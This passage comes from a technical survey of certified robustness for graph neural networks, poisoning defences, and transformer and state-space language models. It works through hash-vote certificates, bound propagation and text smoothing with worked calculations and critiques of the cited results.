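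In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) use separate probabilities for deleting and adding links. In one experiment, they deleted each link with probability 0.4 and added each missing link with probability 0.00002. On their version of Cora-ML, which has 2,995 papers, this removes about 3,400 links and adds about 90.

The certificate is easiest to calculate when the noise only deletes links. Suppose the noise deletes each link with probability 0.8, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly.

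1. An attacker removes seven links. By chance, the noise also removes all seven from 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the original graph's noisy copies. Those copies have the same distribution as the noisy copies of the attacked graph.
2. The network is wrong on 10% of the original's noisy copies. At worst, all of these errors fall within the 21%, which gives the rival labels 48% of the votes after the attack. The right label keeps its majority. With an eighth deletion, the 21% falls to 17% and the guarantee fails.
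3. If the attacker instead adds three links, the noise removes all three from only 51% of copies. The other 49% contain a false link that never appears in the original's noisy copies, so the network could be wrong on all of them. The guaranteed share is 90% of 51%, or 46%, which is too low. With two added links it is 58%.

The same votes therefore certify seven deletions but only two additions. When the noise also adds links, the calculation has more cases. Bojchevski and colleagues sort the noisy graphs by how many of the attacker's changed entries the noise has flipped, since the relative likelihood of the two graphs depends only on that number. They then find the worst network with the same ranking argument used for Gaussian noise. An attack that changes five entries gives six groups, whatever the size of the graph. In an earlier method by Lee and colleagues, the number of groups could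 grow with the square of the input's size. On ImageNet images, the new calculation gave the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days, not counting the time to classify the noisy copies.

The next table gives the average number of word changes certified using each kind of noise for a graph convolutional network, a common type of message-passing network. Each paper contains few of the possible words, so word lists are sparse, like links.

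| Noise | Deleted words certified | Added words certified |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes and adds with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Hides all but 20% of the entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Deletes with 0.6, adds with 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Deletes with 0.8, adds with 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Deletes with 0.8, never adds | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate probabilities helped even more with links, but links were still harder to certify than words. Added links were the hardest, because a typical paper has so few neighbours that a handful of false ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three network types they tested is really robust, especially to changed links.

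The low figures for additions matter less if the graph may already contain false links when the operator receives it. As with inserted words in a text, the operator then needs the certificate against deletions, which is larger. Attackers can also often add links more easily than they can remove other people's.

### Relaxations for fixed and changing links

Bound propagation can certify a graph neural network against feature changes when the links are fixed, because averaging over neighbours is then an ordinary linear layer. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), Zügner and Günnemann bounded how small the correct label's lead could become under any attack that changes up to a given number of words. They also searched for successful attacks, so each node was classed as provably robust, provably vulnerable or undecided. At most 30% of nodes were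 undecided at any attack size on any dataset, so the bounds were fairly tight, but normally trained networks were provably robust only to very small changes.

Changing links is harder to analyse because it changes the averaging. If a paper with three neighbours gains a fourth, the weight of each original neighbour drops from a third to a quarter, and this happens in every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann gave the first certificate for this case in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019). The certificate covers models that score each node from its own features and then average those scores over the graph. The weights come from PageRank, which measures how often a random walk from the target node visits each other node. An attacker who changes links chooses where the walk can go at each step, so the attack is a Markov decision process, a standard kind of planning problem that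 can be solved exactly and efficiently.

The solution is exact when the attacker's changes are limited separately at each node. If there is only one limit for the whole graph, each change leaves the attacker fewer to make elsewhere. Finding the worst attack is then NP-hard for this type of model, and the practical certificate becomes looser. These early methods also covered only node classification, for a few architectures.

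### One attack on many nodes

Certifying nodes one at a time can greatly overestimate an attacker's strength, because each certificate allows for the worst attack on its own node, while a real attacker has to choose a single altered graph for all nodes. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) defines collective robustness as the smallest share of nodes that keep their labels under any single attack on the graph.

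Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes, each certified against two changes, and an attacker can make six changes that each reach at most ten nodes. No node is individually certified against six changes, but a node's label can flip only if at least three of them reach it. The six changes can reach nodes at most 60 times in total, so at most 20 labels can flip and at least 980 nodes keep their labels.

The collective certificate does not identify which 20 nodes might change. It is useful to an operator who wants to limit the total damage, but a user who depends on one prediction still needs a certificate for that node. The gain depends on each change affecting only a limited part of the graph. Each extra message-passing layer extends a change's reach by one link, so in a well-connected graph a few layers can reach most of the nodes.

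### Hashing a graph into votes

Voting defences for image patches limit how many votes a patch can affect. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its votes from parts of a graph instead. A hash function turns the identity numbers of a link's two end nodes into a fixed but random-looking number, which determines which of 30 subgraphs the link goes in. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own links. The same network labels every subgraph, and the most frequent label is the final prediction. Since each link belongs to only one subgraph, adding or removing a link can change at most one vote.

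Suppose 100 subgraphs vote, and the leading label has 70 votes and its strongest rival 24. Each change can move one vote from the leader to the rival. After 22 changes the leader still wins, 48 to 46, and after 23 the two labels tie at 47. Ties go to the label with the lower index, so the lead survives 23 changes if the leader has the lower index and 22 if the rival does. The formula printed in the GNNCert paper gives 23 in both cases, which is one too many when the rival wins ties. The formula in AGNNCert is correct.

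To defend against altered features, GNNCert hashes the nodes into groups and hides the features of all but one group in each subgraph. Combining 30 groups of nodes with 30 groups of links gives 900 subgraphs. Each changed link or altered node then affects 30 votes, so the larger number of votes doesn't by itself increase the number of changes the guarantee covers.

GNNCert's certificate is deterministic and needs 30 network evaluations per graph, compared with 1,000 for the smoothing methods that Xia and colleagues tested. On the MUTAG set of molecules, testing took 8 seconds instead of 25 to 48. GNNCert also had higher certified accuracy in most cases on eight datasets, but the comparison with Bojchevski and colleagues' sparsity-aware smoothing is unfair because Xia and colleagues set the probabilities of deleting and adding a link to the same value, 0.3, which removes that method's main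 advantage. In a molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds, this noise adds about 121 false bonds and keeps about 22 real ones. The experiment therefore does not show how the two methods compare at suitable settings.

AGNNCert extends the approach to node classification and to attacks that mix changes to links, nodes and features. Its link-based version divides the graph as GNNCert does. An inserted node appears in every subgraph, but it cannot send messages to other nodes in subgraphs where it has no links. It can therefore change at most as many votes about another node as it has links. A new node with 500 links could change 500 votes, which would exceed any realistic lead.

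The node-based version removes this weakness. It replaces each link with two one-way links and hashes only the sending node, so all of a node's outgoing messages fall in the same subgraph. A new node, however many links it has, then changes at most one vote on any existing node. A changed link alters the messages in up to two subgraphs, but only one of them can affect the vote on a given target.

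In node classification, neither version covers changes to the target node's own features. These features appear in every subgraph, so an attacker who alters them could change all the votes at once. Li and Wang prove that an isolated node cannot influence other nodes, but this does not protect the isolated node's own label. The guarantee therefore does not cover a fake account that edits its own profile to avoid detection.

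The hash also depends on identity numbers that the attacker cannot reassign. If a program that represents source code as a graph numbers the statements in order, one new line near the top would renumber everything below it and could change most of the subgraphs. Li and Wang acknowledge this problem for systems that compare two pieces of code. It could also affect their test on code vulnerabilities, depending on how the program numbers the statements.

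### What a certified size of 200 means

Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% for nodes at a perturbation size of 200, and about 60% for whole graphs at a size of 10. The size in the link-based version is the number of changed links, including every link of an altered node, whereas an altered node counts as one in the node-based version. The next table shows the loss in ordinary accuracy for a graph convolutional network.

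| Dataset | Task | Undefended | Links hashed | Nodes hashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Nodes | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Citeseer | Nodes | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | Nodes | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Amazon-C | Nodes | 81% | 76% | 76% |
| AIDS | Graphs | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| MUTAG | Graphs | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| PROTEINS | Graphs | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| DD | Graphs | 80% | 79% | 81% |

The loss is at most six percentage points for a certificate covering 200 changes, but on a sparse graph most of the votes make no use of the links. A lead cannot exceed the number of subgraphs, so certifying 200 changes takes at least 400 subgraphs. A typical Cora-ML paper has about six links, and each goes into one subgraph. In the other 394 or so, the paper has no neighbours, so the network labels it from its own words alone. The same network produces every vote, so these votes are identical, and they decide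 the result.

For such a paper, AGNNCert returns the label that the network would give it with no links. An operator could get the same label by leaving out the links, and then no number of false links could change it. The 70% figure at size 200 is a valid guarantee, but on a graph like Cora-ML it mainly measures how well the network classifies papers from their words.

This objection does not apply in the same way to whole graphs, because every link is used in at least one vote. But ten changes can alter a large part of a graph. Molecules in the AIDS set have 16 bonds on average, so ten changes could turn one into a different compound, for which the original label may be wrong.

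Li and Wang also ran AGNNCert on a network of about 2.4 million Amazon products, in which links join products that customers often buy together. The paper lists 51 million links in its introduction but 61.9 million in its table of datasets. With 80 subgraphs, accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and testing took 107 seconds instead of 1.1. The links matter more in this network, because a product with 50 links would have at least one link in about 38 of the 80 subgraphs. The node-based version could certify some products against up to 50 changes.

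*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes graph certificates as limited to "restricted attack models and modest budgets". AGNNCert has relaxed the first limit by allowing mixed attacks. For a single prediction, it is more useful to compare the budget with the size of the target's neighbourhood than with the size of the whole graph. Fifty changes are few compared with the tens of millions of links in the Amazon network, but they equal the number of links an average product has.

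Voting also scales much better than the smoothing method that Li and Wang compared it with, which randomly deletes nodes and links to defend against inserted nodes. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, testing took 60,589 seconds with smoothing and about 45 with AGNNCert. Smoothing used 50,000 noisy graphs, while AGNNCert evaluates the network once per subgraph.

### Poisoned training data

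An attacker may instead alter the training data, an attack called poisoning. In 2021, Levine and Feizi published a voting defence against it called Deep Partition Aggregation. It splits the training data into k separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and returns the most frequent prediction. A hash of each item determines its part, so a poisoned item affects only one classifier. Training must be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same classifier. The vote count then gives the same guarantee as in GNNCert, with corrupted classifiers in place of corrupted subgraphs.

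With k parts, the defender can certify robustness to at most k/2 changes, and so wants many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a CIFAR-10 result with 1,000 parts, which certified 50% accuracy against 392 flipped labels. Each part contained 50 images, enough to train a useful classifier.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to graphs with a method called PGNNCert. It divides each training graph as AGNNCert does and trains a separate network on each set of subgraphs. With 50 sets for node classification and 60 for graph classification, it certified perturbation sizes of up to 25 and 30 respectively, the highest possible with that many votes. On the PROTEINS dataset, the link-based version certified 51.8% of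 graphs against five changed links, compared with 20.5% for bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of whole graphs. At ten links, the figures were 26.0% and zero. Ordinary accuracy usually fell by a few points, although the link-based version lost 11 points on the AIDS dataset.

For node classification, Gosch and colleagues compared PGNNCert with a small network that ignores links. Poisoned links cannot affect this network, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy however many links are changed. PGNNCert's node-based version, run with 60 parts, had lower certified accuracy than this network on every dataset they tested, so they call its guarantee against changed links vacuous.

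Plain partitioning fails because each part has too little data. In the version of Cora-ML used, 843 papers have training labels. With 80 parts, each classifier gets about ten labels to learn seven topics, and accuracy falls from about 79% to about 40%. Splitting the links instead leaves each of 50 parts with about 160 links among 2,810 papers, so almost all the papers in each part have no links. With about 30 or more parts, the ensemble is less accurate than the network that ignores links.

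Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing data with a method called ST-GPA. When the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can safely use the full set of links. ST-GPA spreads the few labels in a part along these links by repeating

S ← αÃS + (1 − α)Y.

Y records the known labels, S holds each node's current score for each label, and Ã takes a weighted sum over neighbours. With α = 0.9, each step draws mostly on the neighbours' scores while pulling labelled nodes back towards their known labels. ST-GPA adds the 50 highest-scoring nodes for each label to the training set, trains a network on the enlarged set, and then adds that network's most confident predictions in the same way.

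When the attacker can change links, ST-GPA first trains a network on the few links in a part. It then adds synthetic links, up to 20 times as many as the original graph had, between nodes that this network confidently assigns to the same class. Finally, it trains a second network on the denser graph. The guarantee still holds because the synthetic data for a part comes only from that part and from data the attacker cannot change, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote.

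These additions generally restored ordinary accuracy to between 70% and 80%. For changed links, it was around 76% with each of the three network types tested. The accuracies of ordinary networks trained on the whole graph show that part of this accuracy can be reached without any links.

| Dataset | Ignores links | Graph convolutional network | APPNP (a PageRank-based network) |
|---|---|---|---|
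| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

A network that ignores links needs no certificate against false ones, so it is the right baseline for ST-GPA when false links are the only threat. ST-GPA has higher certified accuracy than this baseline up to some number of poisoned links, but lower certified accuracy beyond that. On CiteSeer, the baseline beats an undefended graph convolutional network, so the links add little accuracy to protect. The case for ST-GPA is stronger against flipped labels, because ignoring links gives no protection against them.

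Certifying against both attacks together remains difficult on small graphs. When both labels and links are scarce, Gosch and colleagues can use only about ten parts, and they report hardly any usable certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link. ST-GPA also assumes that linked nodes usually share a class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of links join nodes of the same class.

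For very wide networks, an earlier method called LabelCert gives a more exact analysis. It calculates the worst set of flipped labels for an idealised network of infinite width, but it can handle only small problems. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, LabelCert certified 68.7% of nodes against flips of 5% of the labels, and ST-GPA certified 66.5%. At 10%, LabelCert certified 32.6% and ST-GPA 36.2%. ST-GPA's result at 5% varied by 17.8 points between runs, so the comparison shows only that voting is not much worse than LabelCert.

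The label certificate also works on larger graphs. Gosch and colleagues ran it on ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers and about 1.2 million links, where training took 41 seconds per part. The link certificate did not scale to this graph. With one synthetic link for each real one, each part took 68 seconds, so 800 parts would take about 15 hours on their single graphics processor. Useful certificates usually need many more synthetic links.

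### Deeper networks and graph transformers

Relaxations get looser with depth for graph networks, as they do for image networks, but vote-based certificates do not, because they depend only on the labels the networks return. On PubMed, Li and Wang's six-layer network had a certified accuracy two points higher than their usual three-layer one.

Graph transformers let nodes exchange information even when no link connects them. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) attacked five such designs and found that small changes to the links could cause catastrophic failures, in some cases worse than those of message-passing networks. Training on attacked graphs made the transformers much more robust, but it does not certify their robustness.

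Some of the existing proofs also hold for graph transformers. Smoothing works with any network, although Bojchevski and colleagues tested only message-passing ones. Hashing links into subgraphs still means each changed link can affect at most one vote. AGNNCert's guarantees for inserted nodes and altered features do not hold, because they assume that an isolated node does not influence the others. In a graph transformer, an inserted node with no links could affect every vote.

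Gosch and colleagues tested their defence against flipped labels on NodeFormer, a graph transformer, using Cora-ML divided into 40 parts. Partitioning alone gave about 20% accuracy, and adding pseudo-labels raised it to more than 70%. With 40 votes, the certificate can cover at most 20 flipped labels, and it does not cover changes to the links.

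## Bounding transformers and state-space models layer by layer

Graph transformers take attention from language models, where it lets each word of a text influence every other word. Attention is hard to bound even in very small networks. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN did much worse on two tiny vision transformers than on the largest image network. Recurrent and state-space models read a text one word at a time and can do without attention, but errors in their bounds can build up with every word.

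### What attention does to a range

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called its embedding. An attention layer computes three vectors from each embedding: a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant token j is to token i by multiplying i's query by j's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

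Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. This is because the queries and keys both change with the input, as do the softmax weights and the values. Computing the scores in one layer takes 204,800 such products for a sentence of 20 tokens and vectors with 512 entries.

Softmax adds to the difficulty because it exponentiates the scores. If a score can vary by 1 in either direction, its exponential can vary by a factor of 7.4. If the score can vary by 3, the factor is about 400. Bounding each weight separately also ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights can range from 0.5 to 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.1 to 0.3. From the ranges alone, the first two could tie at 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.1, so the second can be at most 0.4, and the first token always gets the most attention.

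Transformers also normalise each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the bounds on the result become very wide. Some verification studies avoid this by testing transformers that leave out the division.

The Lipschitz approach fails for a different reason. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If an attacker moves it from 0 to 0.1, the weights shift towards the second token and the output jumps to 5.8. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, moving the first by only 0.01 changes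 the output by 58. The farther apart the other tokens are, the faster the output can change, and the formula doesn't limit that distance.

A real vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings have a limited range, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as harmless in practice. Bounded inputs give a finite constant, but Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the embeddings. Kim and colleagues instead changed the network so that it scores tokens by the distance between query and key and computes both with the same weights. This version has a global constant, but their L2 bound on it still rises with the number of tokens. If the weights stay fixed, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the bound about 23 times as large, which would shrink a certified radius by the same factor.

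### Two planes above a product

Bound propagation needs linear bounds on each product xy. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Neither x − a nor d − y can be negative, so (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

Starting from (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives a second upper bound,

xy ≤ cx + by − bc.

Each right-hand side is a plane above the curved surface xy. If x ranges from 0 to 2 and y from 1 to 3, the planes are 3x and x + 2y − 2.

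| x, y | True product | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Each plane touches the surface along two edges of the box and lies well above it at the opposite corner. Two more planes bound the product from below in the same way. The first verifier for transformers, which Shi and colleagues published in 2020, always uses the first plane.

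Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound has a crease and so isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, observe that the crease has the same shape as a ReLU. If P and Q are the two planes, the lower one at each point is P − ReLU(P − Q). Verifiers can already replace a ReLU with a line of slope α between 0 and 1, which here gives (1 − α)P + αQ, a weighted average of the planes. Their method, BuFFeT, sets α separately for each product.

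Averaging the two planes can prove a property that neither plane proves alone. Suppose a verifier has to show that xy − 2x − y, whose true maximum is −1, is negative over the same box. The first plane bounds the expression above by x − y and the second by y − x − 2, and both of these can reach 1. With α = ½ the variables cancel and the bound is exactly −1.

BuFFeT has two versions. The optimised version adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent until the proof succeeds or time runs out, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. The rule-based version picks one plane for each product, depending on whether P − Q can go further above or below zero. With the formulas that Liu and colleagues print, however, both distances are always (b − a)(d − c), which is 4 in the example. The rule therefore always gives a tie, and any gain from it must come from how the program breaks ties or from tighter ranges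 than the printed ones.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify short reviews as positive or negative. For each of two datasets, they used transformers with one, two, three and six layers, plus the four-layer TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with about 14.5 million parameters. They ran 140 tasks on each model, 1,400 in all. In each task, the attacker could move one word's embedding within an L1 ball, and the verifier searched for the largest radius at which it could certify the model's prediction.

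With one layer, both versions did about as well as the 2020 method. With six layers, the rule-based version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as that method's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The optimised version did worse than the 2020 method on only one task. The table gives the average time per task, in seconds, on the Stanford film reviews using two graphics processors.

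| Model | 2020 method | Rule-based BuFFeT | Optimised BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| Three layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| Six layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

Exact verification is possible for some attention networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function, and gave the whole verification problem to a solver that handles quadratic constraints. When they applied this method to lane-departure warning models, they found that the transformers were not always more robust than simpler networks. Liu and colleagues consider this approach less scalable than linear bounds.

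### A ball around a word

Synonym substitution swaps one embedding for another, so a certificate for a ball around a word's embedding covers every word whose embedding lies inside the ball. The ball usually contains very few words. Most of its vectors don't correspond to any word, so an attacker can't type them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own balls may contain few meaningful words.

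A larger ball includes synonyms but may also include opposites. Suppose "good" lies at (0, 0), "great" at (0.9, 0.1) and "bad" at (0.1, 0.8). Any L2 ball centred on "good" that contains "great" also contains "bad", so a review classifier that gives the same answer throughout that ball is useless. A rectangle from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) contains "great" but not "bad".

*NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between sentences and regions of vectors the embedding gap. In its experiments with balls, changes that made the regions easier to verify also made them cover fewer new sentences, and vice versa. It recommends building boxes around the embeddings of sentences with altered wording, and rotating each box to fit the embeddings more closely.

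If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, the sentence has 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion, possible versions. A verifier can check them all in one pass by enclosing the vectors for each word and its synonyms in a box. The boxes also contain vectors that match no word, so the proof may fail even when every real substitution is harmless.

### Sets that keep track of shared causes

In attention, changing one word changes the queries, keys and values together. A zonotope can represent this dependence by writing each quantity in terms of shared unknowns. For example, let x = 1 + t and y = 2 − t, where t is between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of x (0 to 2) and y (1 to 3), so its upper bound on xy is 6. The true maximum is 2.25, because x is large only when y is small.

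A polynomial zonotope represents the product exactly, as 2 + t − t². A constrained polynomial zonotope also stores equations that the unknowns must satisfy, such as the attention weights summing to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propagate such sets through transformers in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They still have to bound the final polynomial, and their fast formula gives a bound of 3 in this example.

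The constraints matter most for larger perturbations. On a small two-layer transformer in which every embedding entry could change by 0.1, the constraints reduced the average width of the output bounds from 4,481 to 7.6. Most of that improvement came from normalisation, because no entry in a normalised vector of d entries can exceed √(d − 1), however loose the earlier bounds are.

Zhang and colleagues mainly certify behaviour inside a network, such as whether an attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel) keeps giving the most weight to the same token. They also certify some final predictions. The table compares the share of cases they report as certified with the share that survived their attacks. The second share is an upper limit on what any sound method could certify.

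| Model | Parameters | What must stay the same | Reported as certified | Survived attacks | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Predicted label | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Most-attended token, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Most-attended token, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Next token, among 20 candidates | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18 |
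| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Most-attended token, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 |

The 90% figure for the next token does not cover switches to the other 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues included those tokens, the figure fell to 40%, or 20 of 50 inputs.

Only the first-layer results are fully proven. For later layers, the method approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that error from 30 sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They argue that the results are still sound because a proven bound on the error exists and is larger than the estimate. But an estimate below a proven bound can still be smaller than the true error. On a small four-layer transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven bound, so using the proven bound would make the allowance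 at least 75 times as large. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no false certificates, but this is only weak evidence that the results are sound.

The perturbations are also very small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so a ball of that size contains no other token.

Their method also accepts sets with other shapes. To cover rewordings, they took five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and built a set that contains all mixtures of their embeddings. This set can be up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball. With the ball, two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer both passed every test. With three paraphrase sets, the first head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases and the second in 0% to 57%. The first kept enough attention on the original token in 71% of cases,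 compared with 14% to 71% for the second.

The paraphrase sets therefore reveal a difference that the ball does not. But they differ from the ball in both size and shape, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or shape matters. The evidence is also limited, because all the percentages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests about seven token positions per set.

### When a box has to turn

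A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. In a state-space model such as Mamba, the update multiplies the old state by coefficients and adds a contribution from the new token. Interval bound propagation (IBP) suits this design because the work per token stays the same however long the text is. But each step starts from the box the last step produced, so any looseness in that box can compound.

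*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with a state of two numbers. At each step, (p, q) becomes (0.6p + 0.6q, −0.6p + 0.6q), and the new token adds between −ε/2 and ε/2 to both numbers. The multiplication rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length, so old errors fade. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero.

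IBP has to enclose the turned box in a new upright box √2 times as wide. The shrinking and widening together multiply the width by 0.85 × 1.41, or 1.2. After t steps the bound on each number is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 steps. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. A disc avoids it because turning doesn't change its shape, and in this example its radius stays below 4.7ε.

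Xie and Alanwar use this to sort recurrent models into three regimes.

| How the state changes | Models | Boxes over many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each number shrinks separately, without turning | Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real coefficients | Add no error beyond what arises within each step |
| Pairs of numbers also turn | S4D with complex coefficients, S5, LRU | Can grow without limit |
| The multipliers depend on the state itself | LSTM, GRU | Can grow while true differences shrink |

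Their experiments used small models trained to classify film reviews. In the Mamba-like models, the bounds were very loose at every length of preceding text from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and the looseness changed little with length. Under ordinary training, IBP overstated the effect of tiny changes by a factor of between 508 and 178,000. Certified training reduced this factor to about 2.

In models with complex coefficients, box bounds overflowed on almost every review once the preceding text reached 1,024 tokens. The looseness of disc bounds hardly changed with length. In the limit of infinitely long preceding text, discs certified 89% and 93.5% of reviews on two such models, although only for changes of 10⁻⁸ in each embedding entry. In LSTMs and GRUs, the radius boxes could certify for one changed token fell by a factor of more than 8,000 within 16 tokens. Zonotopes kept a useful radius for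 128 tokens in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM on most reviews.

### Contexts of any length

When the state doesn't rotate, a bound can hold for any number of steps. Suppose a number in the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, and each token can add an error of at most 0.01. Once the error reaches 0.1, the 10% that fades equals the 0.01 that a token can add, so the error can't grow beyond 0.1. Xie and Alanwar apply this reasoning to a whole block of text that repeats before the review, and then from layer to layer. The resulting certificate holds for any number of repetitions, including none, even if the attacker alters each copy differently. Computing it took 0.1 to 0.65 seconds per review on one processor thread.

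The certificate for any length covers only repetitions of one chosen block. Xie and Alanwar can also cover every sequence made from a given set of tokens. In their tests, this certified 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for a minGRU-type model when the set contained a single token, but none when it contained 8 or 64. A tighter certificate exists, but it applies only to infinitely long contexts.

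After ordinary training, at most 0.5% of reviews can be certified for any number of repetitions. Certified training on short texts can reduce the measured error by making the state change more slowly, without improving the bound for long contexts. For example, suppose a number in the state keeps 99.99% of its value at each step and each token adds an error of 0.0001. The error is only 0.05 after a 512-token review, but it approaches 1 as the context grows without limit.

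Xie and Alanwar add the bound for any number of repetitions to the training objective and limit how long the state retains information. With a limit of about 512 tokens, the minGRU-type model classified 83.7% of reviews correctly and certified 72.2% against synonym substitution in the review and in any number of copies of the block. The added term and the memory limit reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points compared with standard certified training. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates but lost 9.9 points of accuracy on average, and two of three training runs ended below 78%. For comparison, the word-level models in the study reached 85.8% to 90.8% with ordinary training.

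Much of this robustness comes from the models' limited memory. A model whose memory spans about 512 tokens is hardly affected by earlier copies of the block, so its certificate for any number of copies is close to a certificate for one. When Xie and Alanwar put 4,096 tokens of neutral text after a review, these models retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate task that required memory, only a memory limit of twice the span the task needed preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

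### The distance to deployed models

Among these studies, TinyBERT (14.5 million parameters) is the largest language model whose final prediction has a fully proven bound. GPT-2 small (124 million) has proven bounds for its first attention layer, but the bounds on its predictions rest on the sampled error estimate. The bounds for GPT-2 medium (355 million) reach only the second layer's attention and rest on the same kind of estimate. Xie and Alanwar's models have two layers and vectors of 64 numbers.

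DeepSeek-V3, an open language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 46,000 times as many as TinyBERT and 5,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to make certification work at that size, because the bounds get looser as models grow, as well as taking longer to compute. GPT-2 medium has three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but it took about 120 times as long per input, and its certified share was lower even though the radius was half as large.

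The tasks are further from real use than one would guess from the parameter counts. Liu and colleagues let the attacker alter one word of a review. The GPT-2 results concern a single next token, while a chatbot's answer may contain thousands. A ball or box around each embedding also fixes the number of tokens, so it can't cover an attacker who adds a paragraph to a prompt. Methods that hide or delete words at random can cover some insertions, and their proofs hold for networks of any size.

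## Smoothing over words and prompts in language models

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to words, as it is to the links of a graph, so smoothing methods for text replace, hide or delete words at random and take a vote over the model's predictions on the altered copies. The proofs again rely on overlap between the copies that the original and attacked texts can produce, because an attacker can't change the model's prediction on a copy that both texts produce.

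### Random synonyms, masks and deletions

SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) replaces words with random synonyms. Its perturbation set contains every text an attacker can make by swapping words for synonyms on a fixed list. Suppose the noise replaces each word with one of 100 similar words, and the lists for "film" and "movie" share 90 entries. Swapping one for the other then changes at most 10% of the votes. If every swapped word has the same overlap, r swaps leave at least 0.9^r of the votes unchanged. Five swaps can lower a label's share by at most 41 percentage points, so a label with 95% of the votes keeps its majority. Six swaps can lower it by up to 47 points, so the majority is no longer guaranteed.

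RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, lets the attacker replace words with anything at all. It hides most of the text behind a mask symbol and classifies what is left. The certificate, which counts tokens instead of whole words, takes three steps:

1. Each copy of an n-token text shows k tokens, which the defender picks at random.
2. The attacker replaces r tokens. The share of copies that show none of the replaced tokens is ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
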